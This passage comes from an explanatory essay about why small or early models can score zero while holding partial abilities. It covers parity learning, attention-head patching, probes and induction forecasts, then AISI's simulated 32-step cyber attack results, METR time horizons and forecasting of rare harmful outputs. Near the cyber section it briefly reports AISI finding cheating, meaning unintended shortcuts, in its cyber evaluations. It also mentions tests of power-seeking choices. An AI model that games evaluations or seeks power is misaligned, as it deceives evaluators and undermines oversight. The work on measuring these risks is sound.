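Grokking needs a memorised solution that gets in the way. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found hidden progress in a task where, in most of their experiments, the networks had nothing to memorise because they saw new examples at every step. Each example was a string of bits, and the network had to determine whether the number of ones among a few particular bits was odd or even, without being told which bits mattered. With 50 bits of which 3 matter, there are 19,600 possible trios, and a network that has found only two of the three does no better than guessing.

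For most types of network the researchers tried, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. Blind search would produce the same pattern, so they looked for other ways to test for it. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, as blind search sometimes would. Runs that began from the same random weights took about the same time even when they saw different examples. Widening the network also sped up learning less than it would have if each extra unit were just another random chance of finding the answer.

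Barak and colleagues' main measure of hidden progress was the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. It grew during the plateau, and it distinguished these networks from ones trained on noise. A small example shows where the growth comes from. The input is five bits, coded as +1 or −1, the target is the parity of two of them, and a single unit starts with all five weights at 1. By my exact calculation, the average first training step increases each of the two relevant weights by three times as much as it decreases each of the other three. The unit cannot compute the parity with any weights, but the training signal already separates the relevant bits from the rest. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap and prove that it also exists for longer strings, though it shrinks as the strings get longer.

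They also prove, for an idealised network, that almost all of the training time passes before the error drops below 49%. Distinguishing 51% accuracy from the 50% expected by guessing takes about 20,000 test questions, so on a test of ordinary size the network would appear to be guessing until shortly before it reached perfect accuracy.

The growing weights are part of what the network will need to compute parity, but for most of the plateau no method of testing the network would produce useful answers. They therefore shouldn't be called a weak form of the ability. The grokking network was different because it already had part of a working circuit, and something else masked the circuit's effect.

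### Attention patterns from a later checkpoint

Both of those tasks are artificial, and the networks are tiny. Baherwani and colleagues, who found that some seeds of the smaller Pythia language models never learn to copy, also examined what changes inside these models when a run succeeds. They had 154 saved copies (checkpoints) from each of ten seeds at five sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters.

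Besides copying a repeated string, the models had to finish a word that had appeared earlier ("tion" after "atten"), continue a numbered list, and name the correct one of two people in a sentence. For each run, the researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most probable. Larger models reached that checkpoint earlier on average.

The probability of the correct token stayed very small until that checkpoint and then jumped. This metric is continuous, like the test loss in grokking, so the jump does not come from a scoring cutoff. The jump may be less abrupt than it looks, since most checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart. A probability can also grow a hundredfold from 1 in 100,000 and still be very small, and PassUntil detected this kind of growth.

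To see what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues looked at the attention heads. A head's attention pattern is a table S of weights that sets how much each token draws from each earlier token. If V holds the information available at each token, the head's output is SV. They tested whether new patterns alone could account for the jump:

1. Run the prompt through the first checkpoint that succeeds and record every head's pattern, S′.
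2. Run the same prompt through the checkpoint before it, replacing one head's pattern with the recorded one. That head now computes S′V, with the later pattern but the earlier checkpoint's own V.
3. Repeat this for every head and rank the heads by how much the correct token's probability rises.
4. Replace the patterns of up to 16 of the top heads together.

Replacing 16 heads in the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the difference in probability, but no single head was enough. Copying, for instance, needed one head that attends to the previous token and another that attends to the token to be copied. Before the jump, both heads spread their attention almost evenly.

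The earlier checkpoint already had most of the machinery. Given the right attention patterns, its own weights could carry the information forward and turn it into the correct token. But it could not produce those patterns unaided, and sampling more of its ordinary answers would not have shown how close it was. I would not say it already had the ability, because the transplanted patterns supply a large part of the solution. When the task is to copy a token, a pattern that points at that token nearly specifies the answer. In the task with two names, one of the heads shifted its attention from "John", the wrong answer, to "Mary", the right one. Under Harding and Sharadin's convention, the success is attributed to the patched network, which computes a different function from the original.

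A patch of sixteen heads covers 4% of the 384 heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia but a third of the 48 in the 70-million-parameter one, so comparisons between the two need some care. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they then used to measure the recovery. When they repeated the ranking with several strings in the largest model, the top heads for different strings overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random choices. This suggests a partly shared copying mechanism, though in one seed the overlap was only 7%.

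The method needs a later checkpoint that succeeds, which is its main limitation for the question of size. Researchers cannot use it on the seeds where the model never learned the task, and those are the closest match to a small model with a flat score.

### The same network with a hint

Baherwani and colleagues got closer to that case by training small networks from scratch on tasks where they knew the right attention pattern. In one task, the network saw 16 bits and had to produce 16 more, each the parity of a fixed selection of the first 16. When each selection contained eight bits, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. A network of the same size learned the task in under 1,000 steps when the researchers added a bias that pushed its attention towards the right bits.

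In the other task, each cell in a row changed according to its own state and its neighbours'. Lengthening the row to 512 cells stopped all progress for 10,000 steps, although the rules were no more complicated. With the bias, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps.

These networks had enough capacity for the solution but did not find it. If small language models fail for the same reason, they lack the ability after ordinary training even though they are large enough to hold it. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern separately, so models with more heads tend to find one sooner. On the parity task, dividing a network of fixed width into more heads sped up learning. Larger networks did not always do better, since adding layers made performance worse, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the task in 10,000 steps. The researchers leave open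 whether these findings apply to models above a billion parameters or to more sophisticated abilities.

### Information the model does not express

A network may also contain the information a task needs before its output layer can express it. The output layer converts the final internal state into a score for each token, and it also has to be trained. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared a model's answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states. One task was to choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". After 512 training steps, 0.4% of the total, a probe classified the subject as singular or plural from the internal states of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia with almost no errors, while the model's own choices were still at chance. Those choices stayed at chance even when the researchers swapped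 in output layers from other points during training.

He and colleagues also trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the output layer learned. They tested a simpler distinction, how common the next token is. With a faster output layer, the model's answers matched the probe's sooner, but the final loss hardly changed. An early comparison between two models can therefore depend partly on their output layers, whatever metric is used.

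But a probe is itself trained, so some of its success may reflect its own learning. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found that on eight tasks, at every model size tested, a probe could extract the correct token before the model could produce it. It warns that this shows only that the information is there, not that the model can use it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), which compared six model sizes at eight checkpoints each, also reports that internal representations become readable before they affect behaviour. For example, a network may represent "keys" as plural before it has learned to make the verb agree.

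The delay also occurs mainly early in training. He and colleagues found that the model's answers later caught up with the probe on several tasks, so a slow output layer explains flat scores better in briefly trained models than in small models that have finished training.

### A forecast from one attention head

If the parts of a mechanism form in a fixed order, detecting an early part might help predict the ability. Howe (2026) tested this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* using induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. After seeing A followed by B, the model predicts B the next time A appears. Induction relies on a head that attends to the previous token, and this head usually forms first. The work is a single-author preprint on small networks, and nobody has replicated it.

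Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, changing only the seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The runs formed the earlier head in almost the same order as they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match), and the head gave a median warning of 975 steps. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it mostly detected a jump already in progress. The narrow range makes the task easier than the correlation suggests, since predicting step 6,525 for every run would never have been off by more than 875 steps. Howe's forecasts were still much more precise. Their intervals were typically 300 steps wide and contained the true time in all 15 held-out runs.

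A warning sign is useful only if it does not appear when the ability will not develop. Howe therefore trained networks that could not acquire induction, some because their training text contained no repetition and others because they had only one layer. The sign gave no false alarms in the first language. Howe then designed another language to provoke them, in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. The early head formed because it helped with this prediction, and it gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where induction could not develop.

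Also requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same moment removed all ten false alarms, but with only ten runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. Because copying is part of the network's behaviour, the revised forecast is no longer evidence that the network makes progress while its score is completely flat.

In the trap language, the head formed because it served an unrelated function, whether or not induction could follow. Finding the head in a small model therefore would not show that the model has a weak form of induction, or even that it is developing one. Public models do pass through a stage where they have the head but not induction. Howe found that OLMo-2 had the early head after a billion training tokens, when it still showed no ability to copy repeated sequences.

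### When a jump counts as emergence

Some researchers think that internal change should decide whether the word "emergence" applies. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) draw on the study of complex systems to argue that a jump in scores is not enough. They say a system shows emergence when its parts become organised so that its behaviour can be predicted from a much shorter description. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and total mass without tracking molecules. This kind of organisation need not appear suddenly. A computer program that works only once its last line is in place does improve in a jump, but Krakauer and colleagues do not count that as emergence.

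The modular-addition network fits the idea of a shorter description well, because five frequencies can replace a long list of individual weights and still account for 95% of the variation in its output scores. The jump in test accuracy had little to do with this organisation, which formed gradually while accuracy was still low. But Krakauer and colleagues are reluctant to call a behaviour emergent when extensive training aims directly at it, and this network was trained only to add modulo 113. Their possible example of emergence is OthelloGPT, a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues have doubts about this example too, because a later study described the representation as a large bag of rules of thumb.

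This sense of emergence is stricter than Wei and colleagues' and addresses a different question. A large model could meet the 2022 definition by memorising more answers, without any reorganisation, and the smaller model would still lack the ability. The stricter definition is still useful because it requires researchers to look inside the network before they call a jump in scores a change in kind. For language models, Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete for every type of emergence claim they review.

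## A 32-step cyber test with ten attempts per model

Anyone can download the Pythia and OLMo models, so researchers can inspect models of known sizes. Companies keep the parameters of most leading models private and do not say how many there are, so a safety tester usually compares a new model with its predecessors instead. When an older model scores zero, the tester still has to ask whether it lacked the ability or had it too weakly for the test to detect.

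The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and a model starts with access to part of it. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The headline result is whether a model completes all 32 steps, so it gives no credit for partial progress, like exact-match scoring of a very long answer.

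### The first completions

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

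AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published later results in July. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four publicly released closed models had by then completed the attack, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it once in 10. (Its size is public: Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, gives it as 2.8 trillion parameters.)

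Earlier models had fewer full-length attempts. AISI stops an attempt once the model has used a set number of tokens, now 100 million. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts at that limit. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex each had five, plus more at 10 million tokens. Two older models, Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, each had ten attempts at 10 million tokens and none at 100 million.

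The last column below applies the rule for zero successes to the first two rows and the Wilson interval to the others.

| Model | Attempts at 100 million tokens | Completions | Completion rates compatible with the result (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 to 45% |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 to 26% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 10 | 3 | 11 to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 11 to 60% |
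| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 10 | 6 | 31 to 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 1 | 2 to 40% |

The difference between 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 is not reliable. If both models had the same true success rate, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time. A result of 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 is also weak evidence of a real difference. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally likely to finish, and 3 of their 20 attempts succeeded, Mythos Preview would have all three successes about 10% of the time.

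The average number of steps is more informative than the number of completions because every attempt contributes to it, even unfinished ones. Mythos Preview's lead of six steps over Opus 4.6 is better evidence of a difference than its three completions. Kimi K3 finished once, but it averaged step 17, barely further than Opus 4.6. A model with a 10% completion rate would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, so Opus 4.6 may have been about as capable as Kimi K3 but less lucky.

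Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also describes the newer Mythos checkpoint as much stronger than the first, and the first as very close to GPT-5.5, though the article relies partly on AISI's own tests.

More attempts would help and are not very expensive. It takes about 40 attempts per model to reliably tell a 60% rate from a 30% rate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 40 would cost about $3,400. Running 300 attempts would cost about $25,500 and, if they all failed, would rule out rates above 1%. According to its list of posts, AISI has since released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where uncertainty is high.

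### Thirty-two steps in a row

If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of completing all 32 is the chance of getting past one step, raised to the power 32. The chance of getting every digit of a long sum right is calculated the same way. The table assumes that an attempt ends at the first step the model cannot get past.

| Chance of getting past each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed |
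|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |

The formula can also be used to estimate the success rate per step from the average number of steps completed. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step and a 21% chance of completing all 32. A model with that chance would fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies 97.6% per step and a 46% chance of completing all 32. Both models finished less often than the formula predicts, but not by enough to reject it.

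On this account, Opus 4.6 had a weak ability to complete the attack and would have shown it with more attempts, but its average of 16 steps is also consistent with having no such ability. A model that always completed the first 16 steps and always failed the 17th would have the same average, and it would never complete the attack in any number of attempts, however good it was at the remaining steps.

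Where attempts stop can distinguish these two cases. If the steps were independent and each had a 95.3% chance of success, only about 2% of attempts would stop after exactly 16 steps. If most of ten attempts stopped there, that would be strong evidence of an obstacle, even though ten attempts are too few to estimate the completion rate well. AISI's charts show the average and the range from worst to best, but not how the attempts cluster.

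The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that such a curve does not show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long attack. Starting new attempts just before the stall would help distinguish the two, because a model that still failed there could not have failed merely because the chain was too long.

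In AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, failing an early step can hide whether a model could complete later ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the range as a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The first Mythos checkpoint never completed it, but AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

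Independence can also fail in a way that makes completion more likely. Suppose a model passes each step with 99% probability in half of its attempts, perhaps because it chose a good plan early on, and with 91% probability in the others. Its average is 95% per step, but it finishes all 32 steps 39% of the time, compared with 19% if the steps were independent. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested models on a separate set of simulated networks, found that results varied widely between repeated attempts and that models struggled with long chains of steps.

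Models have shown partial skill and still failed on other cyber tests too. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, another test of long attacks, and that closed models began to score only after that. In some of Irregular's own tests, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did relevant work on finding weaknesses but scored zero because they did not carry it through to a working result.

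A completed run also needs checking, because a model could finish by an unintended shortcut without having the skills that the 32 steps are supposed to test. In July, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### When more tokens stop helping

A model that runs out of tokens at step 20 may still be able to do step 21. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones. On a set of FrontierMath problems, for example, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million increased the average score by about 12 percentage points.

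McFadyen and colleagues had five attempts from each of five models on The Last Ones, and three of the models were still making progress at 100 million tokens. The newer Mythos checkpoint levelled off at a high number of steps. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, levelled off much lower, and they suggest that it had reached the limit of its ability. This levelling off is better evidence than the absence of completions that Sonnet 4.5 lacked something, because more tokens had stopped helping.

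They compare the average at 100 million tokens with the average at 50 million, and call the curve flat if it rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. One extra step in one of five attempts works out to about 2 points per tenfold increase, which is enough for a model to count as still progressing. A flat curve therefore means that no attempt gained a step in the second half of its budget.

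In the rest of the study, a task counts as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. This rule excludes lucky successes, but it also raises the detection limit. A model that solves a task 10% of the time would meet the rule in only about 8% of sets of five attempts.

### Too few long tasks

Repeating one simulated attack gives no information about other attacks, and tests contain few tasks that long. AISI's suite of shorter, self-contained cyber tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. A model that could solve 39% of all such tasks would have a 5% chance of solving none of the six. Likewise, a model that could solve only 61% would have a 5% chance of solving all six.

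These six tasks also show the effect of the token limit. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has more long tasks but still not many. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of expert work) that the model completes half the time, by fitting an S-shaped curve of success against task length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest.

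The short tasks do little to fill the gap. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives Opus 4.6 as an example. The model solved 94% of tasks lasting between 16 minutes and about an hour, so its 98% success rate on 82 tasks of under four minutes adds almost nothing to the estimate. The estimate depends most on tasks the model solves about half the time, and there are few of these for a strong model.

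For Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's interval was 2.3 times the estimated horizon, down from 4.4 times with the previous, smaller task suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty and notes that no task is longer than 30 hours. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

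With so few long tasks, a weak model's rare successes on them can go undetected. A model that failed all 31 could still be able to solve up to 9% of similar tasks. The S-shaped curve would give that model a success rate above zero at every length, but that would not be evidence of an ability, as with the law fitted to PassUntil's results.

### Harmful behaviour too rare for a test

Developers face the same detection limit when testing for harmful behaviour, where a single occurrence may matter. If a model behaves harmfully once in a million queries, a test of 3,000 queries has a 0.3% chance of revealing it. In five million user queries, the behaviour is almost certain to occur at least once.

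*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to forecast such behaviour from a test in which it never appears. The method measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases.

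1. Convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test.
3. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, where n is the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the line is

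$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

with a negative slope a. Setting S to 1/n and converting back to a probability gives

$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

which falls as n grows. This has the same form as the law that Hu and colleagues fitted with PassUntil, with the number of queries in place of the number of parameters.

As an illustration, let each tenfold increase in queries halve −ln p.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
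|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0045% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 29% |

With these numbers, asking 1,000 queries once each has about a 1% chance of producing the behaviour, while asking 100,000 would produce it about four times. A tester who recorded only whether each answer was harmful would almost certainly see nothing in the first 1,000, even though the elicitation probabilities would already show the trend.

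Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate from the model without sampling. This takes little compute, but it doesn't count answers that give the same instructions in different words.

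They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 test queries to forecast for 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores.

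The forecasts' average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Ten points are few for fitting a line, and one unusual query in a small test can change the line's slope. When Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to choose which of two models to use for generating attacks, they chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice.

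They also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and counting those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. In a third group of tests, the model chose between two actions, one of them power-seeking or otherwise harmful, under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. When the probability of the harmful choice had stayed below 50% throughout the test, the forecast of its highest value was off by 0.14 on average, only a little better than the bell curve, which was off by 0.18.

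All these forecasts assume that the queries in the test are of the same kind as those in use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt their queries to the model's answers would break that assumption. They also checked forecasts over at most three powers of ten. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but a kind of query that appears once in ten million would probably not affect the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000. The forecast could therefore miss a rare, harmful kind of query even if it were accurate for every common kind.

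This forecast, like Kazdan and colleagues' forecast of pass@k, always approaches 100% as the numbers grow, so it cannot show that a behaviour is absent.

When there is no single answer whose probability a tester can read off, measuring a small elicitation probability takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces that number with importance sampling. The method steers a copy of the model towards the harmful behaviour, samples from the copy, and weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If half of the copy's answers are harmful and each is 100,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 5 in a million. Sampling the original model directly would take far more answers to reach that estimate. The estimate can still be too low if the original model misbehaves in ways that the steered copy rarely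 produces.
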